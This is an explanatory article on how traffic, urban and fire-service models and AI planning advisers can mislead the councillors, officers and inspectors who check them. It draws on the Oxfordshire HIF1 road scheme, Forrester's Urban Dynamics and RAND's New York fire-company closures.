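# How planning models and AI advisers can mislead the people who oversee them

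## What is a planning model, and who is supposed to check it?

A planning model is a set of equations or a computer program that predicts how a decision will affect a city, a service or a site. Planners use these models to estimate how much traffic a new road will carry, how high floods will reach or how much housing is needed. Planning models are a type of decision-support system, which gives a forecast, score, summary or recommendation to a person who keeps the formal power to decide. The newest of these tools use artificial intelligence (AI) to read a planning application and draft a view on it.

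An overseer is anyone whose job is to check such advice before or after someone acts on it. Planning officers, councillors, inspectors, auditors and judges all do this. Few of them build or run models themselves. They mostly work from reports about models, and each sees a different part of the evidence.

A road scheme in Oxfordshire shows who sees what. In October 2021 the county council applied for permission to build roads and bridges around Didcot, a town south of Oxford. The plan included a wider A4130, a bridge over the main railway line, a new road across the Thames to Culham and a bypass for the village of Clifton Hampden. The scheme, known as HIF1, was about nine miles long and was to cost about £300 million. Its early steps were ordinary, but the dispute over it went further than most, so more of the checking happened in public.

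### From traffic counts to a forecast

A road model starts with roadside traffic counts, timed journeys, and surveys of where people travel from and to. Modellers divide the area into zones and estimate how many trips people make between each pair of zones. The program assigns each trip to the route that takes the least time and money overall, recalculates the delays from the resulting traffic, and repeats both steps until the traffic on each road barely changes.

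Some of the numbers inside the program cannot be measured directly, such as how much a driver would pay to avoid a minute in a queue. Modellers have to estimate these parameters from samples, as the Department for Transport's *TAG Unit M1.1 Principles of Modelling and Forecasting* explains. Calibration means adjusting a model's parameters until it reproduces data the modeller already has. For example, she might lower the speed on a modelled high street until the computed journey time matches the surveyed one. Validation means testing the model against evidence that nobody used to build or adjust it. She might compare the computed flow over a bridge with a count she had kept aside.

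The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit M3.1 Highway Assignment Modelling* (2026), official guidance for English road modellers, makes the same distinction and gives numbers for the test. On a road that carries between 700 and 2,700 vehicles an hour, the modelled flow should fall within 15% of the count, so a road with 1,000 counted vehicles passes at anything from 850 to 1,150. More than 85% of the roads compared should pass. Just under 15% can therefore fail, and their location matters, because a large error beside the proposed road can spoil the forecast while one ten miles away may be harmless. The Department tells modellers not to write that a model is necessarily fit for purpose because it has met these standards.

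According to the Department for Transport's *TAG Unit M1.2 Data Sources and Surveys* (2022), the independent data come from "the current or a recent year". A model can match this year's traffic closely and still be wrong about traffic a decade from now, for which no counts exist.

Other modellers are best placed to catch an error at this stage. They can ask for the files, the survey dates and the assumptions. National Highways, the government-owned company that runs England's motorways and major A-roads, reviews models that applicants submit. Its *Spatial planning and traffic modelling guidance* lists basic faults: the wrong kind of model for the job, unrepresentative survey data, poor calibration or validation, and unclear assumptions.

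According to the decision letter from the Ministry of Housing, Communities & Local Government (2024), the HIF1 modelling followed a method and scope agreed with the planning authority, and independent reviewers examined it for both the planning authority and the highway authority. But Oxfordshire County Council was both of those authorities and also the applicant. The campaign group Transport Action Network objected to this arrangement, arguing that councils should not decide their own applications. The reviewers may have done their work well, but a reviewer who checks a model against an agreed scope has little reason to raise a question that the scope left out.

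This stage mostly produces flows, delays and journey times. These are proxy measures, quantities that are easy to compute and stand in for the outcome people care about. For example, the hours of delay in a traffic model stand in for how easily someone in Didcot can get to work. Other calculations also use these outputs. In the HIF1 application, the noise, air quality and carbon assessments all drew on the traffic modelling, so one mistake in the traffic figures would have affected all three, even though they look like separate pieces of evidence to a reader.

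### From a forecast to a decision

A planning officer next turns the technical documents into a report for councillors, usually with a recommendation. The officer can read the consultants' full reports and question specialists, while councillors see what the officer selects. Courts accept that deciding how much information to include is part of the officer's expert job, according to Estates Gazette's *Thurston Parish Council v Mid Suffolk District Council*.

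Oxfordshire's planning committee met over two days in July 2023 and voted 7–2 against the road. In Appleford Parish Council's *£300m HIF1 Road Scheme turned down by Councillors at Planning Hearing*, one of the objectors gave much of the credit to Richard Webber, a councillor who said he did not believe the expert's traffic modelling. The reasons the parish council lists for the refusal are about policy, starting with harm to the Green Belt (protected land around cities) and conflict with the county's own transport plan. A councillor at such a meeting can question officers, draw on local knowledge and vote no, but has no practical way to test the model.

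A week later the government called the application in, which meant a minister would decide it instead of the council. An inspector, Lesley Coffey, held a public inquiry that sat for 21 days between February and May 2024. An inquiry gives overseers much more to see, because objectors bring their own experts and each side cross-examines the other's.

Much of the argument about carbon was about induced demand, which is travel that occurs only because a road adds capacity. Mr Ng, a witness for a group of local parish councils, argued that the county had left out induced traffic and so underestimated emissions by a factor of 3.9. He relied on research into 63 other road schemes. The applicant's witness replied that many of those were motorways and tunnels, quite unlike HIF1, and that some were more than 12 years old. Coffey preferred the model built for the scheme. She found it robust and saw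 no reliable evidence that the road would induce traffic. The minister agreed and granted permission on 11 December 2024.

Suppose instead that the committee had approved the road in 2023, relying on its officers' report. Opponents could then have asked the High Court to quash the permission. The judge's review would have been narrower than the inspector's. The court asks whether the report, read fairly and as a whole, materially misled the councillors on a point that bore on their decision, and whether anyone corrected the error before the vote. Local Government Lawyer's *Court quashes grant of planning permission for 73 homes* describes a Surrey case in which a judge quashed a permission because an officer's reports had "seriously and materially" misled the committee. In another case, reported by Estates Gazette, a claimant argued among other things that the officer's advice about traffic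 at local junctions was wrong, and lost. The judge distinguished minor errors from seriously misleading advice.

This test protects councillors much less from a bad model than from a bad summary, because an officer who accurately reports a poor forecast may not have misled anyone in the court's sense. When councillors follow the officer's recommendation, a court can reasonably infer that they also adopted the reasoning in the report. *Officer reports to committee* (Goudie, 2019) quotes this principle from a Welsh case of the same year.

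Officers already decide 96% of planning applications in England without a committee, using powers that councils delegate to them, according to *The National Scheme of Delegation*, a briefing from the law firm Foot Anstey. Until recently each council set its own rules for which applications officers could decide, and many let a single councillor send a case to committee, as Local Government Lawyer's *Streamlining the planning system* describes. National regulations with a start date of 31 October 2026 replace those local rules, and *LPA functions*, a note from the barristers' chambers 11KBW, points out that officers must now always decide some types of application. One officer may therefore be the only person overseeing an application for a loft conversion.

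### Forecasts, recommendations and reasons nobody can see

The traffic model in Oxfordshire forecast that, without the scheme, the network would reach gridlock by 2034. The minister still had to weigh that against the damage to the Green Belt and the landscape, and did so openly in a letter that states the weight given to each harm and benefit. A tool that recommends a decision has already done some of this weighing by the time a person looks. *Speeding up planning decisions with AI* (Larter and Thacker, 2026) presents a current example, PlanAssist, as a tool for routine checks on householder applications. According to the British government's press release *AI tool to slash planning decision times* (2026), the prototype gives officers an initial assessment, while people "remain the final decision makers". Whether a tool forecasts or recommends, the committee or the officer legally makes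 the decision. But the type of tool affects how much of the reasoning people have to do before signing, and therefore how much of it gets a second check.

Checking the reasoning is harder when it is out of sight. Opacity is the condition in which an overseer cannot see why a system gave its output, as when a site scores 4 out of 10 for suitability and no one at the council can find out why. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016), an article about systems such as credit scoring and spam filters, separates three sources of opacity, and all of them have planning versions:

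- Secrecy. A consultancy refuses to release the code of its land-value model because it sells that model for a living.
- Technical complexity, which Burrell approaches from the reader's side and calls technical illiteracy. The council publishes its traffic model in full, and the committee cannot read it.
- Learned behaviour. An AI system trained on thousands of past decisions marks a house extension as unacceptable, and even its developers cannot trace what in the drawings led to that result.

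A disclosure rule deals with secrecy but does not help a councillor who cannot follow the equations, though an independent expert might be enough for that. When the behaviour is learned, there may be no explanation to disclose or translate, and overseers have to rely on testing what the system does across many cases. A single AI product can have all three problems. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers keep much of what they know about their systems private and cannot always predict what behaviour will emerge when they train a new one.

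### How an overseer can be misled

The simplest way a planning model or AI adviser can mislead people is by giving wrong advice that they follow. The underlying habit is giving automated advice more weight than the evidence warrants, which psychologists call automation bias. People with this bias act on bad advice, and they also miss problems that the system failed to flag. Bengio and colleagues trace both forms to research on aviation and monitoring tasks. For example, a planning officer shows the bias if she approves an extension because the software listed no constraints, although a map in the same file shows the house inside a conservation area. Experiments have also found the bias among users of AI, and its strength varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

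Acting on a forecast can also make it look right. This is called performativity: people act on a model or forecast, and their actions change the thing it describes. If a council builds a road to carry the traffic in a forecast, and the new road attracts enough drivers to fill it, later counts will match the forecast even if it was poor. The HIF1 decision shows how a forecast and a decision can depend on each other. The minister accepted that the network would be at gridlock by 2034 without the road, and that the area's planned housing and jobs depended on the road. If the gridlock forecast includes traffic from homes that nobody would build without the scheme, it overstates the harm of refusing permission. A councillor could ask whether the forecast includes that traffic without knowing any of the mathematics.

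A weak test can also mislead the overseer. The overseer sensibly asks whether anyone has validated the model and is told yes, but the modeller may have tested it on data that had already shaped it, or on today's traffic when the decision depends on traffic in ten years' time. Such a test provides little evidence that the advice is sound.

These failures can combine. For example, a modeller might adjust a model to a set of traffic counts and then "validate" it on the same counts. The model passes and forecasts 2,000 vehicles an hour in ten years' time on a route where only 1,500 would travel without a wider road. The officer repeats the figure, and the committee approves the widening after being told that the model is validated. The extra lanes attract 500 trips an hour that no one would otherwise have made, so ten years later an auditor counts 2,000 vehicles and records the forecast as accurate.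 The council has spent money on a mistake even though nobody lied or skipped a check.

Overseers also fail when they ignore good advice, so distrusting every model would not solve the problem. Algorithm aversion means rejecting automated advice that is better than one's own judgment. For example, a committee might dismiss a sound flood forecast because none of its members has ever seen the field under water. Aversion can be hard to tell from healthy scepticism. Councillor Webber disbelieved a traffic model that an inspector, who had far more evidence, later found robust. Her finding counts against him to some extent, but it concerned the quality of the method and the weakness of the objectors' alternative. The forecast runs to 2034, so it cannot yet be fully checked against actual traffic.

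## Why did the city simulations of the 1960s persuade people?

The traffic model behind the Oxfordshire road scheme forecast traffic on one road network up to 2034. In 1969 Jay Forrester, a professor of management at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published a model that simulated a whole city over 250 years. His book, *Urban Dynamics*, concluded that job creation, training, federal aid and, above all, low-cost housing made declining cities worse.

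Forrester was an engineer with no training in city planning. He had managed the design of Whirlwind, a pioneering digital computer that led to North America's air-defence system, and had then built models of corporations. Wood (2012), in *The Engineers and the Urban System, 1968-1974*, describes how he began modelling cities. John Collins, who had just stepped down as mayor of Boston, needed an office with disabled access at MIT, and the free one was next to Forrester's. The two men talked regularly, and Forrester built his model from those talks and from the advice of developers and businessmen who had helped Collins rebuild central Boston.

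### How the model city works

The model tracks nine stocks, which are quantities that build up or run down over time, like water in a bath. They are three kinds of business, three kinds of housing and three classes of people: managers, workers and the "underemployed", meaning people who are unemployed or have part-time or unskilled work. According to Clancy and Zaini's *Questioning Forrester's Ethics*, 22 flows fill and drain these stocks.

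In the model, buildings move from one category to the next as they age. According to *An Answer from the Computer* (1971), an account of the model in the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson, a new enterprise becomes a mature business after about 12 years, starts to decline after another 20 and disappears 30 years later. Housing for managers becomes housing for workers after about 30 years, and housing for the underemployed 50 years after that. As buildings age, business premises hold fewer jobs and homes hold more people, so an ageing city tends towards too many residents and too few jobs.

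Migration drives the rest. Forrester set the yearly inflow of underemployed people with an equation that comes to this:

arrivals = 0.05 × (underemployed people + workers) × attractiveness

Attractiveness is a multiplier that equals 1 in normal conditions. Forrester computed it by multiplying five factors: the chance of moving up into skilled work, the supply of cheap housing, public spending per head, the supply of jobs, and the size of any low-cost housing programme. If attractiveness doubles, the inflow also doubles, but only gradually, because Forrester assumed that people's perceptions take about 20 years to adjust to a change.

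The run begins with mostly empty land. For about a hundred years businesses, housing and population grow quickly. Then the land fills up and new building slows sharply, because developers must knock down an old building before they can put up a new one. The existing buildings keep ageing, cheap housing accumulates, and underemployed people move into it. After some smaller ups and downs the city settles into permanent stagnation, with few new businesses and many people who cannot find decent work.

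Forrester then simulated four programmes in the stagnant city, each for fifty years, and the Harvard Crimson reported the results. Public jobs for the underemployed attracted so many newcomers that the city ended up with the same problem on a larger scale. Forrester generously assumed that job training would cost the city nothing, reach 5% of the underemployed each year and turn every trainee into a skilled worker, but migration still cancelled nearly all of the benefit. Outside money for schools, health and welfare left the city with 8% more underemployed people and raised the ratio of underemployed people to jobs by 9%.

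In the model, a low-cost housing programme did the most damage. It was meant to build homes for 5% of the underemployed each year but built enough for only 2.5%, because land and labour ran short. Even so, it took land that new businesses needed, drew in more poor households and raised taxes. Forrester preferred to demolish 5% of the city's worst housing every year and encourage new businesses, and under that policy the simulated city recovered within fifty years.

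### Where the housing result comes from

Most of this result follows from the migration equation. In a simplified version without births or promotions, arrivals and departures balance when attractiveness, the product of the factors, equals 1. If a housing programme raises the housing factor to 1.25, people keep arriving until crowding, job shortages and strained budgets bring the product back to 1. If the housing gain lasts, the product of the other factors must fall to 0.8, since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1, so the poor get better housing but worse job prospects.

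The same arithmetic explains why demolition works in the model. If the city cuts the housing factor to 0.8, the other factors can rise to 1.25 before newcomers arrive in large numbers. Scarce housing keeps people out, and those who remain have better chances. Forrester also made the housing programme a separate factor, so a programme attracts migrants just by existing, in addition to the effect of the homes it provides.

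The assumption about land sharpens the conflict. Louis Alfeld directed MIT's urban dynamics programme from 1970 to 1975. In *Urban dynamics* (1995), a retrospective with the same title as the book, he explains the rule that construction speeds up as a city begins to fill, then slows as the last good sites are taken. The city's boundary never moves, so every plot used for cheap housing is one that a new business cannot have.

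The model treats the world outside the city only as a source of migrants and a place for them to go. If demolition pushes a family into the next town, the model counts one fewer underemployed household and the city looks healthier. That measure might satisfy a mayor, but it could not satisfy a national government, which is responsible for the next town too. Averch and Levine make this objection in *Erratum*, a correction to their own article on Forrester, where they say that each city would pursue a laissez-faire policy that benefits "productive" economic forces. The journal had mistakenly printed their comment as part of a quotation from Forrester.

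Forrester also set the strength of each relationship by judgment. According to Wood, he used no empirical evidence to build the model and relied on Collins to say whether it looked right. Aaron Fleisher, a professor of urban planning at MIT, complained that the book contained no data to support the relationships it assumed, and called it "entirely groundless". The political scientist Ida Hoos objected that Forrester called some outcomes desirable and others undesirable without explaining why, so his comparison of policies rested on intuition despite the model's equations.

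The most serious omission was race. The model assumes that people move freely towards better conditions, but in 1968 lenders, sellers and property covenants kept Black families out of many suburbs. Clancy and Zaini found that Forrester mentioned prejudice in a footnote and then included it in a constant. In an appendix, he tested what happens when underemployed people cannot easily leave, but he did not treat the barriers as policies that someone could repeal. Knocking down a family's home affects the family differently if it cannot leave a declining district than if it chose to move there for the cheap rent.

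When later modellers at MIT and elsewhere added suburbs and split the city into as many as 16 zones, ageing buildings still produced decline, so the general theory still held when the model's boundary changed. The policy advice held up less well, because a plan that appeared to succeed in one zone could cause harm in another. James Hester, a researcher in the same MIT laboratory as Forrester, said his own results invalidated Forrester's specific policy conclusions.

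### The defence, and the towns that tried the model

Forrester answered the complaint about data by arguing that social scientists measure quantities such as the vacancy rate separately, while a city's behaviour depends on how those quantities are connected. In his view, if the connections are right, errors in many of the numbers hardly matter.

William Patterson, an engineer who liked the general approach, found a weakness in this defence. In Reason's *The Limits of "Urban Dynamics"* he asked readers to imagine a visitor in an overheated building who opens a window, unaware of the thermostat beside it. The cold draught switches the heating on, and the rest of the building gets hotter. Forrester said that cities resist correction in the same way. But in his model every variable reacts to the others and nobody can adjust the equivalent of the thermostat, so the model was bound to resist correction.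 Patterson concluded that this resistance was a property of the model and that Forrester had not shown that cities share it.

Wood counts Garn and Wilson (1970), in the Urban Institute paper *A critical look at urban dynamics*, among the critics who found it ridiculous that only experts in Forrester's method should decide a city's future. Brewer and Hall (1972) worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that also built models for New York's fire department. Their *Policy Analysis by Computer Simulation*, whose subtitle called for appraisal, reviewed both Forrester's book and its critics. Garry Brewer had already argued, in *Evaluation and Innovation in Urban Research* (1970), that the field lacked an agreed set of questions for judging a simulation. Without one, a competent modeller and a competent critic could judge the same simulation on different questions and fail to address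 each other's points.

The MIT group tested its model in Lowell, a declining mill city in Massachusetts with 12% unemployment. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) gave the group about $210,000 for the test and appointed a committee that included some of the model's harshest critics. Alfeld's team calibrated the model by altering a few parameters until it reproduced Lowell's historical growth. The team's only hard data for testing the model's account of Lowell's past housing and jobs came from the census and some newspaper stories. The committee refused to accept relationships in the model that lacked published support, and HUD decided that the project had nothing to offer.

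Lowell's politicians were more receptive and, on Alfeld's account, took seriously the advice to save land for jobs. When a company offered the school board an empty factory at a bargain price, the board turned it down so that industry could use the building. Six months later Wang bought it and moved in 1,000 jobs. Alfeld is certain that the model helped, but he admits that nobody could separate its influence from everything else happening in Lowell. The board could have reached the same decision without the model, by noticing that the city had 12% unemployment and hardly any vacant industrial land.

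The later applications had little to do with reviving poor cities. In Boston, Alfeld's group criticised the city's ten-year plan at a series of lunches but changed very little. Concord, a prosperous suburb where he and Forrester lived, wanted to stop growing. Its residents used small models to think about what makes a place attractive, then bought up building plots and limited the expansion of utilities. The population rose only from 15,000 to 16,500 in twenty years, while the value of a house that had cost $42,500 rose to more than $300,000. The town stayed pleasant because newcomers could not afford it, which fits the theory quite well. In Marlborough, where Alfeld became planning director, he won support for a plan based on the theory without mentioning the model.

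At Palm Coast, a new town in Florida, the developer wanted a model partly to persuade state officials that it didn't need to build as much affordable housing at the start. It argued that older homes would become cheap in time. Work on the model intensified before hearings and died down once the company had its permits. Alfeld counts Palm Coast as a success because planners used the model to test ideas and because the population was on target in 1992. But the officials saw a model whose sponsor needed a particular answer, and a population target is easier to hit when the company that set it also controls construction.

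The book had a similar influence in Washington. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, President Nixon's adviser on urban affairs, praised it in a letter to Forrester in February 1969 and passed it around the White House. Nixon's staff were looking for reasons to cut the previous administration's social programmes, and Wood infers that Moynihan cared more about Forrester's conclusions than about how he reached them. HUD, the department that would have had to use the model, rejected it, and Clancy and Zaini find that city planners never adopted it widely. So people who already doubted the programmes got arguments from the model, but there is much less evidence that it changed what any government did.

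### San Francisco and the large land-use models

Forrester modelled an imaginary city, but other modellers of the 1960s tried to reproduce real ones, district by district. In *Models and Techniques for Urban Planning*, Lee compared the appeal of such models to that of a wind tunnel, where engineers can test a model aeroplane before anyone flies the real one. A planner could likewise try out a policy before anyone had to live with it. By June 1967 there was enough of this work to fill a conference at Dartmouth College, and the Highway Research Board published the proceedings as *Urban Development Models* (1968).

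A land-use model predicts where homes and jobs will go. One influential design, by the economist Ira Lowry, starts with jobs whose location does not depend on local customers, such as those in a steelworks. Suppose there are 1,000 of these jobs and each supports 2.5 residents. The program places those 2,500 people in districts within reach of the works. If every five residents need one worker in a local shop or school, the 2,500 residents create 500 more jobs, and those workers also need homes. Each round of new jobs is half the size of the last, so the total settles at 2,000 jobs and 5,000 residents. Predicting which district each household will choose is much harder than this arithmetic.

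The consulting firm Arthur D. Little built San Francisco's model under the federal Community Renewal Program, which paid cities to plan renewal for the whole city instead of one site at a time. The model simulated the private housing market in two-year steps. It sorted households by characteristics such as income and size, and homes by type, condition and location. If too many households wanted one kind of home, its rent rose, and simulated owners built, converted or repaired homes when the rent would cover the cost. A planner could change the zoning or add public housing and run the model again.

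The detail was attractive, but it also made the model very hard to supply with data. For example, sorting households into 100 kinds, homes into 20 kinds and the city into 100 districts would give 200,000 combinations. The city had roughly 300,000 households, or an average of one and a half per combination. No survey could measure how households behave in groups that small, so the modellers had to fill in most of the values by assumption. Crecine (1967) was already warning in *Computer Simulation in Urban Research* that a lack of data was holding back simulations of urban growth.

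Brewer later wrote a book about the San Francisco model and a Pittsburgh model built under the same programme. DeLeon (1973), in *Problems in Urban Modeling*, called the book's criticisms incisive and listed the four standards Brewer applied: pragmatic, technical, theoretical and ethical. A model that runs without errors can still fail the pragmatic standard if nobody at city hall can use it. Brewer's 1970 paper drew on two attempts to build simulations for policymakers. In them he had found technical and theoretical faults, but also salesmanship and participants who wanted very different things from the work. The last two problems are hard for an overseer to see because the final report contains the maps and tables but not the sales pitch.

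### Lee's seven sins

The best-known attack on these models came from the planner Douglass Lee, whose article *Requiem for Large-Scale Models* (1973) charged them with seven "sins":

1. Hypercomprehensiveness. The modellers tried to represent too much of the city at once and to serve too many purposes with one model.
2. Grossness. For all their size, the models gave results too coarse for the decisions people had to make. Alfeld concedes a version of this about *Urban Dynamics*, which could not tell a city which street to repave.
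3. Hungriness. They needed enormous amounts of data, as the San Francisco example suggests.
4. Wrongheadedness. The equations often did something other than what the modeller claimed. For example, a modeller might say that households choose where to live when a limit elsewhere in the program has in effect placed them.
5. Complicatedness. So many parts interacted that nobody could follow them, and errors compounded. If Forrester's five factors were each 10% too high, attractiveness would be 61% too high, because 1.1 multiplied by itself five times is 1.61.
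6. Mechanicalness. A computer rounds numbers, takes steps in a fixed order and repeats a calculation until someone's stopping rule ends it. Any of these can affect the answer, and a reader may take the effect for a finding about the city.
7. Expensiveness. The models cost a great deal of money and staff time for what they delivered.

Lee wanted planners to start from a particular policy problem and build the simplest model that would help with it. Faster machines and better data have since eased two of his seven sins, the models' need for data and their expense. They do much less for two others, wrongheadedness and complicatedness, because a cheaper computer also lets a modeller add more parts.

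Britton Harris, a planner at the University of Pennsylvania and a leading advocate of urban models, replied in 1994 that Lee had been wrong about modelling and had harmed planning. The second charge has some merit, because planners who stop learning to build models also lose the skill they need to question a consultant's model. But harm to planning would not show that Lee was wrong about what the models of the 1960s did. Lee returned to the subject that year and, according to Geertman and Stillwell, reaffirmed his criticisms.

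By then many developers had turned to planning support systems, which combine maps, spreadsheets and smaller models to assist a planner's own work. Geertman and Stillwell describe these systems as partly a reaction against black-box models. Decades later, researchers were still testing them against Lee's list. *A Rating Framework for Planning Support Systems* (Phelan, 2009) turned the seven sins into criteria for rating the new tools, and *Forty years after Lee's Requiem* (te Brömmelstroet, Pelzer and Geertman, 2014) asked in its subtitle whether the field had got beyond them.

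### What made the models hard to resist

Forrester's reputation came from Whirlwind and the air-defence system, which engineers could see worked. That record showed that he could design a computer, but it was much weaker evidence that he knew how poor families choose where to live. A reader who could judge neither skill might easily assume that he had both because he had the first. Collins added the authority of a former mayor, although his advice came from one city and one side of its politics.

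The computer added to this authority. MIT's urban laboratory had an IBM System/360 Model 67, a machine few people could use, and Forrester compared the task with the computing behind the Apollo space programme. He was right that a person cannot work through dozens of interacting equations in her head, but the computer only worked out what the equations implied. It could not test whether cheap housing attracts migrants as strongly as Forrester assumed, and its 250-year graphs would have looked just as precise if that assumption had been wrong.

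Forrester's most effective argument was that intuitive solutions to complex social problems "will be wrong most of the time", a point Moynihan repeated in a speech to engineers. A councillor who found the housing result absurd had therefore already been told to distrust that reaction. Good and bad models can both contradict common sense, so nobody can tell which kind they have from the surprise alone. It also helped that some readers were not surprised. According to the review in Reason, a libertarian magazine, the conclusions would not shock readers who already favoured laissez-faire.

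Checking the model took a lot of work, and most of it fell to the people who doubted the model. Members of the HUD committee could not test their own ideas on the MIT mainframe and did not want to rely on Alfeld's team to interpret the results. The team asked them to propose alternative hypotheses. HUD replied that a weak assumption does not become sound because its critics lack a better one. *A Book Review of New Tools for Urban Management* (Brewer, 1972) describes a similar gap across the field between the tools analysts had and what policymakers needed and could understand.

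Alfeld blames the committee for having neither the time nor the inclination to learn the method. He is partly right, since requiring published support for every relationship would also block a sound new theory. But the model was used to recommend demolishing poor people's homes, so it was reasonable to expect its builders to supply the evidence. The committee could ask its main question, what the relationships were based on, without a computer.

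## What happened when New York used models to close fire companies?

The analysts who modelled New York's fire service had far better evidence for their equations than Forrester had for his. They went to fires with the crews, slept in firehouses and spent months cleaning up the punch cards that recorded five years of alarms. From 1972 the city used their models to help choose which fire companies to close. In the same years, fire and abandonment emptied much of the South Bronx, and people still disagree about whether the closures were to blame.

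### The Fire Project

A fire company is a crew with its own vehicle, usually an engine that pumps water or a ladder truck. Between 1963 and 1968, the number of alarms in New York rose from 116,000 to 227,000 a year, while the city's firefighting resources hardly changed. Some companies went out more than 8,000 times a year, nearly once an hour. *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science* (Green and Kolesar, 2004) describes what came next from the modellers' side, since Peter Kolesar was one of them. Mayor John Lindsay's administration hired the RAND Corporation to work on several city problems, and RAND's Fire Project ran from January 1968 to September 1975. The project cost about $500,000 a year, less than the cost of a single fire company.

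The department had already tried the obvious remedy, adding companies, with disappointing results. In July 1967 it put a new company, Engine 85, in the same Bronx firehouse as the overworked Engine 82, expecting to halve Engine 82's workload. In 1968 Engine 82 was still the busiest company in the city, and Engine 85 was second. In *“The Fires...” by Joe Flood*, Catherine O'Hagan Wolfe quotes RAND's explanation. Dispatchers had to send three engines and two ladder trucks to every alarm if that many were free. On a busy evening they often weren't, so many alarms got a smaller response. Engine 85 mostly went to alarms that would otherwise have had fewer engines, often as an unneeded second or third engine at a rubbish fire or false alarm, and the total number of trips went up.

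RAND worked this out with a computer simulation, described in Carter and Ignall's *A Simulation Model of Fire Department Operations* (1970). The simulation let the team compare ways of placing and dispatching companies without testing them on the city, where a failed experiment could kill people. The remedy for the Engine 85 problem was "adaptive response", in which dispatchers in districts with many fires sent fewer companies at first to alarms that were less likely to be serious (Ignall, Kolesar and colleagues, *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies*, 1975).

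### The square root law

Kolesar had spent countless days in a room papered with maps of firehouses, working out the effects of one policy after another. He wondered aloud why there was no simple law of fire protection. Edward Blum, the project leader, replied at once that response distance falls with the square root of the number of companies, because distance is the square root of area. Developing and testing the idea took months. Kolesar and Blum (1973), in *Square Root Laws for the Fire Engine Response Distances*, supported it with theory, simulated data and real measurements. The law is:

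average distance = k × √(area ÷ number of companies free)

Here k is a constant that depends on things such as the street pattern. If a city has four times as many free companies, each one covers a quarter of the area. That smaller area is half as wide, so the average trip is half as long.

Suppose an invented district of 16 square miles has 16 companies and the city closes two. If every company is free, the average trip becomes √(16 ÷ 14) times as long, a rise of about 7%. If some companies are already out at fires, the closures take a bigger share of what is left:

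| Companies already out | Free before the closures | Free after the closures | Rise in average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 14 | 7% |
| 4 | 12 | 10 | 10% |
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 22% |

With ten companies out and two closed, the average trip is twice as long as it was when all 16 were free. The example slightly understates the harm from the closures, because longer trips would also keep each company out for longer.

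The Bronx had evenings like this. About half its fire companies were typically unavailable at eight o'clock on a summer evening in 1968, according to a RAND report that Wolfe quotes. If about half the companies in the invented district were unavailable, the rise would be about 15%.

A daily average can hide the bad hours even if it allows for busy companies. Suppose ten companies are out for four hours each evening and all 16 are free for the other 20 hours. The average number free is 14.3, and putting that figure into the law gives a rise of 8%. But the rise during those four hours is 22%, and in New York both real fires and false alarms peaked in the evening. RAND's analysts knew this and proposed several ways to put more companies on duty in the evening, but the firefighters' union defeated all of the proposals.

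The RAND team knew that fire companies get busy, and several of its models allowed for this, including the simulation and an algorithm that moved free companies into areas left without cover. RAND's *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Company Travel Times* (1974) included the alarm rate and the time that companies spent on each alarm, and RAND said that recent changes to the city's fire companies were based partly on it.

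The weak point was the firehouse-siting model, which the team developed in 1975. It used a computerised map of alarm boxes and firehouses to estimate how long a company would take to reach each box, and past alarms to show which boxes mattered most. But it assumed that every company was at its firehouse and ready to leave. According to Green and Kolesar, this was the project's simplest and most influential model, and it played a central role in the later closures. RAND's *A Parametric Model for the Allocation of Fire Companies* gave a general picture of how many companies each region needed, but RAND warned that it "cannot be used to evaluate specific locations". An official choosing between two firehouses would therefore use the siting model, which ignored whether neighbouring companies were busy. He could have tested the choice in the full simulation, but that took more work.

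### From distance to deaths

Officials cared more about travel time than distance, but nobody in the department knew how fast fire engines went, so the team asked crews to time their trips. The union resisted at first, and some stopwatches hit firehouse walls or fell off trucks without explanation. The surviving data fitted a simple pattern. On a short trip, the vehicle is always speeding up or slowing down, so the time grows with the square root of the distance. A short trip that becomes 22% longer therefore takes only about 11% more time. On a longer trip, the vehicle reaches a cruising speed, and each extra mile adds the same amount of time. According to MTAS's *Estimating the Travel Time of Fire Apparatus*, ISO, which rates fire protection for insurers, still uses a RAND equation to estimate travel times.

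The experiment's data had a gap that mattered in the Bronx. Wolfe explains that the team recruited companies with moderate workloads because recording every trip seemed too much work for the busiest ones. The team also timed only trips that began at a firehouse, so the data missed crews that went straight from one fire to the next, as some did all night at peak times.

Response time was a proxy for deaths and damage. Thomson (2012), in the magazine Fire Engineering, quotes a 1975 article in which the RAND team presumed that faster responses would save lives and property, "even though the magnitude of the effects is unknown".

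The team later tried to measure the effect in RAND's *Fire Severity and Response Distance* (1977), using data on 115,000 building fires in New York between 1968 and 1970. They counted a fire as serious if it had destroyed more than 15% of the building's contents. In wood-frame and other non-fireproof buildings, the share of fires that were serious when the first company arrived typically rose by about 5% for each extra mile. The study's other comparisons are proportional, and if this one is too, the effect is small. If the average trip in the invented district is 0.6 miles, a 22% rise adds 0.13 miles, which would turn 1,000 serious fires into about 1,007.

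This result is partly in the modellers' favour, because it suggests that slightly longer trips did little harm by themselves. But it also suggests that response distance was a poor guide to losses, so officials could keep distances short and still miss what made fires destructive. The study covered only the first company to arrive. A closure can also delay the second engine or the next ladder truck, and firefighters need all of them at a large fire.

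The way the department compared districts was also a problem. John O'Hagan, the fire chief who became commissioner in 1973, explained the method in an affidavit that Judge Cannella quotes in *Towns v. Beame* (1974). The department divided the city into 21 regions and seven types of fire hazard. It used a RAND model to find areas with faster responses than others of the same type, then looked there for companies to close, so it was treating a fast response as a sign of spare capacity.

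Thomson objects that responses were fast in those areas because the city had put extra companies where there were many fires. Suppose closing a company in one district adds 15 seconds to the response to each of 400 serious fires a year. Closing one in a quieter district adds 40 seconds to the response to each of 50 serious fires. The first closure causes 6,000 seconds of delay a year and the second only 2,000. But if the busy district still has the faster average response afterwards, a department that wants equal response times will close the company there.

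Comparing only districts with similar hazards reduces this problem, and O'Hagan's categories did take account of alarm patterns. RAND's parametric model also let managers decide how much to favour a low city-wide average response time over equal response times across regions. That choice is political because it determines whether a household in a quiet suburb gets a slower response than one in a crowded tenement.

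### The closures in court

In November 1972 the city disbanded six of its 375 companies and moved seven others. Ignall and colleagues estimated that these and other changes saved more than $5 million a year. When a worse budget crisis came, the mayor's office asked for more closures. According to Green and Kolesar, the city had closed 24 company locations by 1978 and permanently disbanded 10 of the companies.

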